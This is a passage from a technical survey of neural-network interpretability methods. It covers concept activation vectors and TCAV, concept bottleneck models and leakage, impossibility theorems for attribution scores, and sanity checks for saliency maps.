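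They then trained networks on synthetic pictures of birds in ten classes. One body part defined each class, and all other parts were random, so the networks had to rely on the defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. In two of three networks, the difference of means gave a score at the maximum distance from 0.5, which is 0.5, while the classifiers gave smaller distances. In the third, every method reached the maximum. The measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 would count as much as a score of 1.

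Pahde and colleagues also compared the estimated directions with the true one in a standard image network. The difference of means was closer to it than the classifiers' directions were at all 13 layers they tested. However, they defined the true direction as the change in activations when they added the concept to a picture, which somewhat favors an estimator that subtracts average activations. As expected, the classifiers were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

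They recommend a classifier for detecting whether a concept is present, and a difference of means for measuring how the logit changes when the concept increases. TCAV is meant for the second purpose, although its original version uses a classifier. A difference of means also has a weakness, since it includes everything in which the concept examples differ from the random ones on average. Repeating TCAV 500 times with the same estimator would not reveal either problem. FastCAV, another estimator that Schnoor and colleagues describe, subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. The result always has the same direction as the difference of means, so it gives the same TCAV score.

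### What TCAV found in image classifiers

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3. They took concept examples from other datasets and an image search engine, and none of the concepts was a class the networks were trained to predict.

Many of their scores come from relative CAVs. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs pointing in similar directions, which makes their scores hard to tell apart. For a relative CAV, the user replaces the random examples with examples of competing concepts, so the CAV for "striped" might separate striped textures from dotted and meshed ones. The resulting score is relative to those competing concepts, and choosing different ones can change it. With only two concepts, swapping them reverses the direction, so a high score for one means a low score for the other.

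Some results matched common sense. "Striped" mattered for zebra, "red" for fire engine and "Siberian husky" for dogsled. Others revealed unintended associations. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class apron, and a concept for one racial group was relevant to ping-pong ball. For dumbbell, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, even though Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept. Earlier researchers had generated images that strongly activated a network's dumbbell unit, and these showed an arm holding the dumbbell. Texture influenced the zebra class in earlier layers, while the racial concept's influence on ping-pong ball grew toward the output.

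Agreement with common sense or earlier findings is encouraging, but it does not establish what these networks computed. Kim and colleagues had an approximate answer to compare their results with only in the caption experiment. A high score for "female" shows that a step in that direction usually raises the apron logit, but not how many aprons the network would miss if it ignored gender.

One medical test of TCAV used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if untreated. The grades ran from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). Doctors base these grades on visible signs, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for that level and a low score to an irrelevant one.

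At level 1, mild disease, the results partly disagreed with medical practice. One type of aneurysm had a relatively high score although it is typical of level 2. This was consistent with the network's frequent mistake of grading level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor consulted by Kim and colleagues said she wanted the model to give that sign less importance at level 1. The explanation was thus specific enough for her to suggest a correction, though she was only one expert. TCAV cannot make the correction itself, and nobody made it by other means to see whether the errors disappeared.

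### Concepts that a single yes-or-no direction cannot describe

A doctor may want to know how the size of cell nuclei affects a model's prediction. For such continuous concepts, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replace the classifier with a linear regression. They measure the concept in each example, then find the direction in the activations along which the measurement rises fastest. The sensitivity is again the dot product of this direction with the gradient.

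They summarise the sensitivities of many inputs as

Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

where R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the regression captures. A concept gets a score near zero if the regression fits badly or if its effect varies widely between inputs. Dividing by the largest absolute score then puts all the concepts between −1 and 1.

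Graziani and colleagues tried this on a network that detects tumors in images of lymph node tissue. Greater contrast within the nuclei pushed the network toward "tumor", with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. A closer relation between the brightness of neighboring pixels pushed it strongly the other way, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The regression also produced a direction for the Euler coefficient, a measure related to holes in a shape, but the fit was so unstable that the direction may have been random. The significance test ruled out this concept when it used Br, which weights by the quality of the fit (p = 1.0), but might have kept it with the TCAV score, which counts signs (p = 0.01).

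Other concepts have no single direction even if they are simply present or absent. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) consider a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer must arrange the four classes so that flat boundaries can separate them, but it need not put the two striped animals on the same side. If tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners of a square and lions and cows occupy the other two, no straight line can separate striped from unstriped animals, even though the four clusters are distinct.

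Concept activation regions represent a concept as a region of the network's activation space, which can consist of several separate clusters. A classifier with a curved boundary finds the region. The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie inside it. On new examples, these classifiers were substantially more accurate than linear ones, especially in the deeper layers.

For each class and concept, Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared the scores with the share of the class's inputs that people had labelled as showing the concept. The correlation was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV on bird photographs, 1.00 and 0.60 on handwritten digits, and 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeat recordings. TCAV suggested, for instance, that yellow wings were relevant to the American crow. But the TCAR score uses neither a gradient nor the logit, so a network that encoded stripes and then ignored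 them would still get a high TCAR score for zebra. The comparison therefore shows that regions describe what a layer encodes better than vectors do, but it does not show what the network uses.

Concept gradients keep the derivative and let the concept curve. Suppose a concept is present to the degree a₁² + a₂², the squared distance from the origin. At (1, 0) it grows fastest in the direction (1, 0), and at (0, 1) in the direction (0, 1), so no fixed CAV is right for both points. Bai and colleagues instead train a second network g to measure the concept, usually by retraining part of the original network on concept labels. They then compute, at each input,

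CG = (∇g · ∇h) / ‖∇g‖²

This is the rate at which the logit changes per unit of the concept when the activations move in the direction that increases the concept fastest. If g is linear, ∇g is the same everywhere, and this rate differs from the conceptual sensitivity only by a positive factor. The two therefore have the same sign and give the same TCAV scores.

Bai and colleagues ranked 112 concepts by importance for each of many bird photographs and checked how many of the concepts that people had assigned to the bird were among the top 30. With Inception-v3, concept gradients ranked 98 percent of them in the top 30, and TCAV ranked 73 percent. This test, too, compared the rankings with what the bird looks like, which may not be what the network relied on. The second network adds uncertainty because, if it detects the concept from information that the original network does not use, the two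 gradients may not align even though the concept matters. Bai and colleagues try to limit this problem by choosing the latest layer that still contains enough information to predict the concept.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

All these methods explain a network after training, and the network may not have arranged its activations in terms of the user's concepts at all. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts in. One part of their network, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input x, and another part, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone:

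label = f(g(x))

For knee X-rays, g might detect bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and f would compute an arthritis grade from them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change that entry, and f recomputes the grade. This is closer to what the retinopathy doctor wanted, although it changes a concept's value in one case rather than its importance in general. However, people must choose the concepts before training and label them in the training data.

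Koh and colleagues trained such models in several ways. An independent bottleneck trains f on the correct concept labels. A sequential bottleneck trains g first and then trains f on what g predicts. A joint bottleneck trains both parts together to minimise

error on the label + λ × (sum of the errors on the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts count. On the X-rays, all three did about as well as an ordinary network. In identifying 200 species of birds from 112 concepts, the ordinary network was wrong 17.5 percent of the time, the joint bottleneck 19.9 percent, and the other two about 24 percent. The bottlenecks were wrong about a bird's concepts only 3 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for linear probes on the ordinary network. A linear CAV for these concepts would therefore have had a weaker basis in the ordinary network.

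In the sequential and joint versions, the label can depend on more than which named concepts are present, because f receives a logit for each concept instead of a yes or no. A logit can take any value. Suppose g gives "black wings" a logit of 1 for crows and 3 for blackbirds. A reader sees that both birds have black wings, but f can also use the difference between the logits to separate the species. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it, because any information that helps f reduces the error on the label.

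The bird results are consistent with leakage. The joint bottleneck's species error was about four percentage points lower than the sequential one's, although their concept errors were nearly the same, at 3.1 and 3.4 percent. Koh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the joint model's freedom to modify the concepts to do the task better. Such changes don't affect concept accuracy as long as each logit stays on the correct side of zero.

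Training f on plain yes-or-no labels prevents it from learning such a code, but g may still recognise a concept from the wrong part of the picture. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. A crow is therefore labelled as having black wings even when its wings are hidden, and g can predict that label from anything that identifies a crow. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined the same two tasks, and Cai, Wang and colleagues cite it in *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) as evidence that many concepts in these models are not what their names suggest. The 2021 paper reports that its results depend heavily on λ.

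Cai and colleagues tested a later version in which each concept has a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information. They compared the vectors for bird photographs with those for the same birds on different backgrounds. The vectors often changed considerably, even though the birds and their concepts stayed the same.

Leakage also complicates the corrections that Koh and colleagues designed these models to allow. If the logit for "black wings" also carries information about the species, replacing it with a standard value for "yes" erases that information. The predicted species may then change even though the user has only confirmed the model's prediction that the wings are black.

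## What has been proved about both kinds of explanation

The examples so far show that gradients and concept vectors can mislead in particular networks. Several theorems show that some of these failures can occur across whole classes of networks, no matter how accurately the software computes the scores.

### Attribution scores and the effect of a change

Suppose a model predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, and an explanation gives the borrower's income a positive score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that inferring from this score that a higher income would raise the prediction can be no better than guessing if the method that produced the score is both complete and linear. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that switches inputs from baseline values to their real ones in different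 combinations and averages each input's effect.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output from the baseline. For integrated gradients, the baseline is usually a single input, while for SHAP it is often the average output over the training data. Linearity requires that if the features do not interact, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), feature j gets the same score as it would from f_j alone.

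A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0. Completeness then leaves no choice, because the score has to be f(2) − f(0). Consider two models that run in straight lines between these values:

| | f(0) | f(1.5) | f(2) | f(2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, although A rises around the input and B falls. Scores can also differ when the behavior around the input is the same. If A started from −3 instead of −1, the feature's score would be 3, although A would be unchanged between 1.5 and 2.5. The same construction works with many features if the function ignores all but one, because by linearity that feature gets the score it would have alone.

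The theorem covers any rule that uses the score to decide between two kinds of behavior near the input, such as rising and falling. If the rule recognises every falling model at least 90 percent of the time, it also mistakes some rising models for falling ones at least 90 percent of the time. In the worst case, the rule is therefore no better than answering "falling" at random 90 percent of the time without looking at the model.

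The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value and that some baseline values lie outside the range of interest. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to combine any behavior of interest near the input with a few straight pieces elsewhere, such as rectifier networks of moderate size. Linear models are not rich enough, and all the common methods give the right answer for them.

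For a small enough change, the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Complete and linear methods can fail even then, because their scores also depend on what the model does at a distant baseline. Integrated gradients uses that baseline to deal with saturation. In the earlier saturated example, its score of 1 was the correct change in output from the baseline, but a small increase would have changed the output by 0. The theorem does not apply to TCAV, because conceptual sensitivity is also a plain derivative. However, this derivative is reliable only for small steps.

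A worst-case theorem does not show whether training ever produces the troublesome models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the average case. For the simple family f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at x = 1 between 25 and 50 percent of the time, given a mild condition on the baseline.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range to see how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around an input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing, but the test treated single pixels as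 features, so it does not show whether a map can find the right region of a picture.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To check whether an output depends on a feature, a user can try n random values of it within a distance δ. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

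1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a 92 percent chance. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of evaluations at roughly 20,000, and it grows exponentially with the number of features. The user also has to know L, which is hard to bound tightly for a large network. Direct queries are therefore practical for testing a few suspected features but not for searching a whole image.

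### Adding the same amount to every logit

Most gradient maps, and TCAV, differentiate a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that a classifier's probabilities do not determine its logits. The probability of class c is

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

where the z's are the logits. Adding any function g(x) to all of them multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, exp(g(x)), which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every input, but the gradient of every logit changes by ∇g(x). Since g can be any function with a gradient, the gradient map of a logit can be made to show anything. The argument assumes only that the network's answers depend on the logits through these probabilities.

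Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to VGG19, an image classifier, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to make a coarse map of the image. The map of the logit now highlighted the upper left corner for images of a soccer ball, a maze and a dog, while the map of the probability did not change.

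The altered network appears to rely on a shortcut, such as a watermark in the corner, but the highlighted corner influences its answers no more than before. Further training would not remove the addition, because the training error depends only on the probabilities.

The argument extends to concepts. The step from here to TCAV is a deduction, not a result that either pair of researchers published. Let h_c(a) be the logit of class c as a function of a layer's activations, and add g(a) to the logits of all classes. The conceptual sensitivity along a CAV v becomes

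∇h_c(a) · v + ∇g(a) · v

If g(a) = K(v · a) and v has length 1, the second term is K. When K is large enough in magnitude, every sensitivity has the same sign as K. In the earlier worked example, the sensitivities along (1, 0) were 1, −1, 0.5 and 1.5, which gave a TCAV score of 0.75. Adding 2a₁ to every logit raises the sensitivities to 3, 1, 2.5 and 3.5, and the score to 1. Subtracting 2a₁ makes all four sensitivities negative and lowers the score to 0. The network's predictions are identical in all three cases. Repeating the procedure with new random examples would not reveal the problem as long as the new CAVs pointed in roughly the same direction.

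Differentiating the probability removes the ambiguity but brings back saturation, because a probability close to 1 can barely rise and so its gradient is close to zero. Differentiating the difference between two logits avoids both problems, because g cancels and the difference can keep growing. A TCAV score for "zebra minus horse" would measure whether stripes favor zebra over horse, which is narrower than whether stripes matter for zebra.

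Nobody adds such a function to a network in ordinary training, yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret offer a hypothesis about why. A classifier's logits can also serve as an unnormalised model of what pictures of each class look like, with the probability density of a picture x within class c proportional to exp(z_c(x)). The gradient of the logit then shows which changes would make x more typical of class c. If training happens to bring this implicit model close to the real distribution of pictures, the maps will look sensible.

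To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on small photographs with an extra objective that rewards such agreement. Its gradients became more structured and did better in tests of explanation quality, and reducing the agreement had the opposite effect. The extra objective lowered the network's accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 percent in the main version. The experiment supports the hypothesis but does not prove that it explains ordinary networks.

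If the hypothesis is right, a good-looking map can still be a poor guide to the network's decisions. For example, a map may highlight a zebra's four legs because they make the picture more typical of zebras, even though they don't help to tell a zebra from a horse.

### Rankings of correlated features

Two networks can be equally accurate and rely on different features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can simultaneously be faithful to each model, stay the same when the model is retrained from a different random seed, and order every pair of features without ties.

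The proof is short and depends mainly on the assumption that training can produce one model that relies more on feature j and another that relies more on feature k. A faithful ranking must put j first for one model and k first for the other, so no single ranking is faithful to both. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption from symmetry, because when two features carry the same information, nothing in training favors one over the other. They also checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical deductions. Lean can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a real network.

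The practical evidence comes mainly from tabular data. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. For two interchangeable features, retraining reverses the order about half the time. They propose averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models and accepting ties. That is feasible for small models, but hardly for a large language model. The average also describes what models trained on the data tend to use, not what one particular model uses.

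Integrated gradients has both completeness and linearity, so the preprint is mistaken when it summarises the work of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist. The instability result does not depend on that claim. It limits what a user can conclude from one network about the task, or about the next version of the same model, but it does not show that a gradient misdescribes the network it came from.

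### Exact questions that are hard to answer

A gradient is cheap to compute, but many questions that users would like to ask are not cheap to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied three of them for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output:

- What is the smallest number of inputs that must change to reverse the answer?
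- What is the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee the answer, whatever the others are?
- If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to "yes"?

For multilayer perceptrons, the decision version of the first question is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The second question is harder, because checking a proposed set means confirming that no setting of the other inputs changes the output. The third is #P-complete, the counting equivalent of NP-complete. For a linear classifier, the first two questions are easy, but the third is still hard.

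The first result relies on a network's ability to imitate a logical formula. With inputs of 0 and 1, NOT x is 1 − x, and x₁ AND x₂ is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is a single rectifier, so any formula can be written as a network of about the same size. Suppose the formula is false when all its inputs are 0. Deciding whether any change to those inputs can reverse the network's output then means deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which is the standard NP-complete problem.

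In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) applied this kind of analysis to circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce some behavior of the whole. They showed that many versions of the search for a smallest circuit are intractable, and that many remain so even when researchers accept an approximate answer.

A circuit can be much easier to find if a researcher only requires that it work and contain at least one component it cannot do without. The researcher can list the components in any order and consider removing them one after another. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some point removing the next component must break the behavior. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million components. The circuit left just before that removal meets both requirements, but it may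 be far larger than necessary.

These are worst-case results. The proofs use networks built to encode difficult formulas, and trained networks may have a structure that makes the same questions easier to answer. Programs that solve logical formulas handle many large industrial problems despite the same worst-case hardness, but nobody has shown that large trained networks are generally easy cases. Gradients and TCAV scores take little computation because they measure the effect of a small step at given points, but that effect does not answer any of the three questions.

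### How much a concept vector varies

A CAV depends on which random examples the user happened to draw. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how fast this dependence fades as the number of random examples, N, grows while the concept examples stay the same. For a CAV β_N from logistic regression, a common linear classifier, they proved that

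√N (β_N − β_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero

where β_∞ is the direction that the CAV approaches. The variance of the CAV therefore falls in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many random examples cut the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third.

The proof treats the CAV as a statistical estimate whose random errors average out over many independent examples. It assumes that the random examples surround the average concept example in every direction, that extreme activations are rare, and that the classifier converges as N grows. Because the last assumption includes the existence of the limit β_∞, the theorem gives the speed of convergence but does not show that the limit represents the concept. Conceptual sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as 1/N. Wenkmann and Garreau observed the same trend for images, tables, text and image-text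 combinations, and for several ways of estimating a CAV.

The concept examples are a second source of error. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the covariance of a difference of means as

Σ_random / n_random + Σ_concept / n_concept

where each Σ is the covariance of the activations in one set and each n is its size. With 50 examples in each set and equal covariances, raising the number of random examples to 5,000 removes only about half the variance. The rest comes from the 50 concept examples, which are usually the ones that are expensive to collect.

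The TCAV score can remain unstable even when the CAV is precise. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute the levelling off mainly to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero. TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, and a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign for these inputs.

This can improve slowly, even in a simple model where the estimated sensitivity of one input follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, and N is the number of random examples. The chance that TCAV counts the input as positive is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is a tenth of σ, the chance is 76 percent with 50 random examples and 99.9 percent with 1,000. If μ is a hundredth of σ, it is only 62 percent with 1,000. If μ is zero, it stays at 50 percent however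 many examples are used.

The variance can persist however large N gets only if some inputs lie exactly on the border, which should be rare. Saturated inputs do not count, because their sensitivity is zero for every CAV and so never changes sign. In their main argument, Wenkmann and Garreau support the plateau with intuition and with experiments with N up to 300. Inputs that are merely close to the border could explain a plateau over that range. For a user with a few hundred examples, it makes little difference whether inputs are on the border or just close to it. Since all inputs share the same CAV, the sensitivities of many inputs can also change sign together and change the score a lot.

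Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results to get a stable score, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. They recommend computing a single CAV from all the examples if the goal is a stable direction.

### Replacing the sign count

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split the examples. Splitting leaves each run with fewer examples, so its CAV is noisier and its score moves toward 0.5. In the model above, with μ a tenth of σ, a single CAV from 1,000 examples gives a positive sign 99.9 percent of the time. If those examples are split into five runs of 200, each CAV does so only 92 percent of the time.

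The alternative, α-TCAV, keeps one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. An input with sensitivity S contributes Φ(αS), which is near 1 for a clearly positive sensitivity, near 0 for a clearly negative one and exactly ½ at zero. A very large α gives the ordinary score, and a very small one makes every score ½.

Schnoor and colleagues derive two settings for α from the normal model. The first gives the same expected result as averaging s runs, with variance that is no larger. The second, α = √N/σ, makes the contribution equal to the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value. For a whole class, they first divide each input's sensitivity by its standard error, because noise in the CAV affects some inputs more than others.

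For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, their formulas give these variances:

| Method | Variance of the input's contribution |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one run | 0.25 |
| Average of five runs | 0.05 |
| α-TCAV, set to match five runs | 0.032 |
| α-TCAV, set to give a probability | 0.083 |

None of these values shrinks as N grows, because both settings of α increase with N, which cancels the gain in precision. Smoothing reduces the instability of a neutral concept without eliminating it, and the setting with the clearest meaning gives a noisier score than averaging five runs. A fixed α would let the variance fall toward zero, but the score would lose both interpretations.

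On photographs of birds, with ten attributes and ten species, the version that matches five runs had the lowest variance of the methods compared, but the order of the concepts hardly changed. Smoothing would therefore be of little use to people who only want to know which concepts rank highest, though it could help those who compare a score with a threshold more.

The same experiment also showed an error that smoothing cannot fix. An attribute such as a wing color is more common in some species than in others, so a CAV for it may partly represent those species. Schnoor and colleagues built a second, balanced reference direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. Its scores often differed considerably from those of the original, unbalanced direction. For some smoothed methods, the error measured against the balanced direction grew slightly with more examples,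 as the CAV got closer to the unbalanced one.

The choice of random examples creates a similar problem, because a different kind of random example gives a different direction, however many the user collects. In the earlier example, the concept examples averaged (3.5, 1.5) and the random ones (1.5, 1.5), which gave a score of 0.75. If the random examples averaged (3.5, 3.5) instead, the direction would be (0, −1) and the score 1, and if they averaged (3.5, 0.5), the direction would be (0, 1) and the score 0.

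In *Concept Activation Vectors*, the same group explored the worst case by searching for a direction that would push a small-photograph classifier's sensitivities for chosen classes toward whichever sign they wanted. They shifted the TCAV scores accordingly. They searched over activations, so the result does not show how far someone could shift the scores just by choosing unusual pictures. But a TCAV score has a definite meaning only if the user also reports what the concept was compared with.

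### Whether a concept is a direction

A CAV represents a concept as a single direction. The idea that networks do the same is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave it a precise form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They start from pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The logit of a word t is a · u_t, where a is the model's final activation vector and u_t is a fixed vector for that word. The concept is linear in the output vectors if the differences

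u_queen − u_king, u_woman − u_man, …

are all positive multiples of one vector w.

If this holds, a linear probe can measure the concept. The logit of "queen" minus that of "king" equals a · (u_queen − u_king), which is a positive multiple of a · w. Measuring the activations along w therefore shows which of the two words the model gives the higher probability.

Park and colleagues define a second direction for changing the concept. Moving the activations along it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting concepts that can vary independently, such as whether the text is in English or French. This direction can differ from w, but they prove that the two coincide under a suitable redefinition of the dot product, which they estimate from the model's vocabulary. The distinction between the two directions resembles the earlier one between a classifier's normal and a difference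 of means.

These theorems cover what follows if a concept is linear, but whether a given concept is linear in a given model has to be tested by experiment. Park and colleagues found evidence that many word-pair concepts are linear in Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Such concepts have two opposite values, so they are well suited to being represented by a single direction.

Days of the week do not fit this pattern. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They found the days arranged in a circle, in their usual order, within the models' activations. When they changed the position on the circle, the models' answers changed accordingly, so the models were using the circle to answer.

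If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, no single direction moves every day toward the next. Suppose Monday is at angle 0 and each following day is 360/7, or about 51, degrees further on. At Monday, the direction toward the next day along the circle is (0, 1). A small step in that direction also moves Sunday and Tuesday forward, but it moves Wednesday, Thursday, Friday and Saturday backward. Any other fixed direction also moves some days backward, because its forward and backward effects cancel over the seven days.

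A CAV for "Monday" could still work, since a straight line can separate one point on the circle from the other six. But a single vector cannot represent the day of the week as a quantity that advances. Two directions together describe the circle completely, so linear tools can still describe the activations easily. But TCAV tests one direction at a time, and its user would not learn that a second one was missing from a larger sample or a smoother score.

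## Experiments that test gradient maps against a known answer

Nobody knows the correct gradient map for a real network, and completeness fixes only the sum of its scores. If experimenters remove the pixels that a map marks as important and the logit drops, it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from damage to the picture, as Wang and colleagues point out. Experimenters therefore change the network or the data in a way that has a known effect, and look for that effect in the maps. The best-known tests of this kind date from 2017 to 2021 and used image classifiers much smaller than current language models.

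### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should at least change when the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception-v3 with random ones in 17 steps, working down from the logits to the input. After each step, they compared the new map for a picture with the original. They also randomised single layers, and repeated the tests on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

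In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has memorised arbitrary labels and does no better than guessing on new pictures.

Two of the methods alter the gradient to get cleaner pictures. An ordinary backward pass sets the gradient to zero at every rectifier that was off in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets it to zero wherever it is negative. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the coarser map from Grad-CAM, which sums the activation grids of a late layer, each weighted by its average gradient.

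The maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every weight in the network was random. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit.

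For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps. They used the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and two measures of the maps' visual structure. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

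An example with four pixels, whose values are (0, 0, 1, 5), shows how both can be true. With gradients (2, −1, 1, −1), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 1, −5). With the unrelated gradients (−3, 2, −1, 1), it gives (0, 0, −1, 5). The two maps are identical if signs are ignored, because the pattern comes from the image itself, but they have opposite signs at every pixel with a nonzero score.

The measures also gave conflicting results for Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM as passing. But on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, its maps for Inception-v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did.

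They also noticed that the least sensitive maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. To see why, they analysed a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a rectifier at each position and a final sum. Changing a pixel affects nine units, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the units that are on. The units are all in the same state across an even patch of sky, so the gradient there is constant. The pattern of active units changes at the edge of a wing, and so does the gradient. The outline therefore appears even when the filter's weights are random, and a viewer can easily mistake a neatly drawn bird for evidence of what the network learned.

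### The dispute over the tests

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected early to ignoring signs and showed that their method passes the weight test when the comparison keeps them. This agrees with the signed correlations from 2018, but it does not help a reader whose map displays only brightness.

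Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network can respond only to the digit, and a faithful map of that network would highlight it. Maps of the trained and random networks may therefore look similar because there is nothing else to highlight, even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld suspected the same problem with ImageNet, where one centered object often fills the image.

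They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, each with 99 percent accuracy. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random networks.

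These example maps show that guided backpropagation depends on the weights. It is still not a safe check on an ordinary photo classifier, where its map can look nearly the same whether the network is trained or random. Yona and Greenfeld concluded more broadly that if both methods pass the test on well-chosen tasks, passing is too weak a condition for choosing between them.

Binder and colleagues raised a different problem, which is that noise does well in these tests. One factor in the SSIM of two maps A and B is

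(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is this factor. A method that outputs random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Plain gradients resemble noise in deep rectifier networks, as Balduzzi and colleagues found, so some of their success in the test may come from being noisy.

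Randomising the upper layers also changes a network less than one might expect. If the remaining lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. A theorem of Binder and colleagues covers the case where two groups of units of equal size connect to a unit in the next layer through random weights averaging zero. If one group's activations are ten times as large as the other's and its contribution is positive, the smaller group's contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time.

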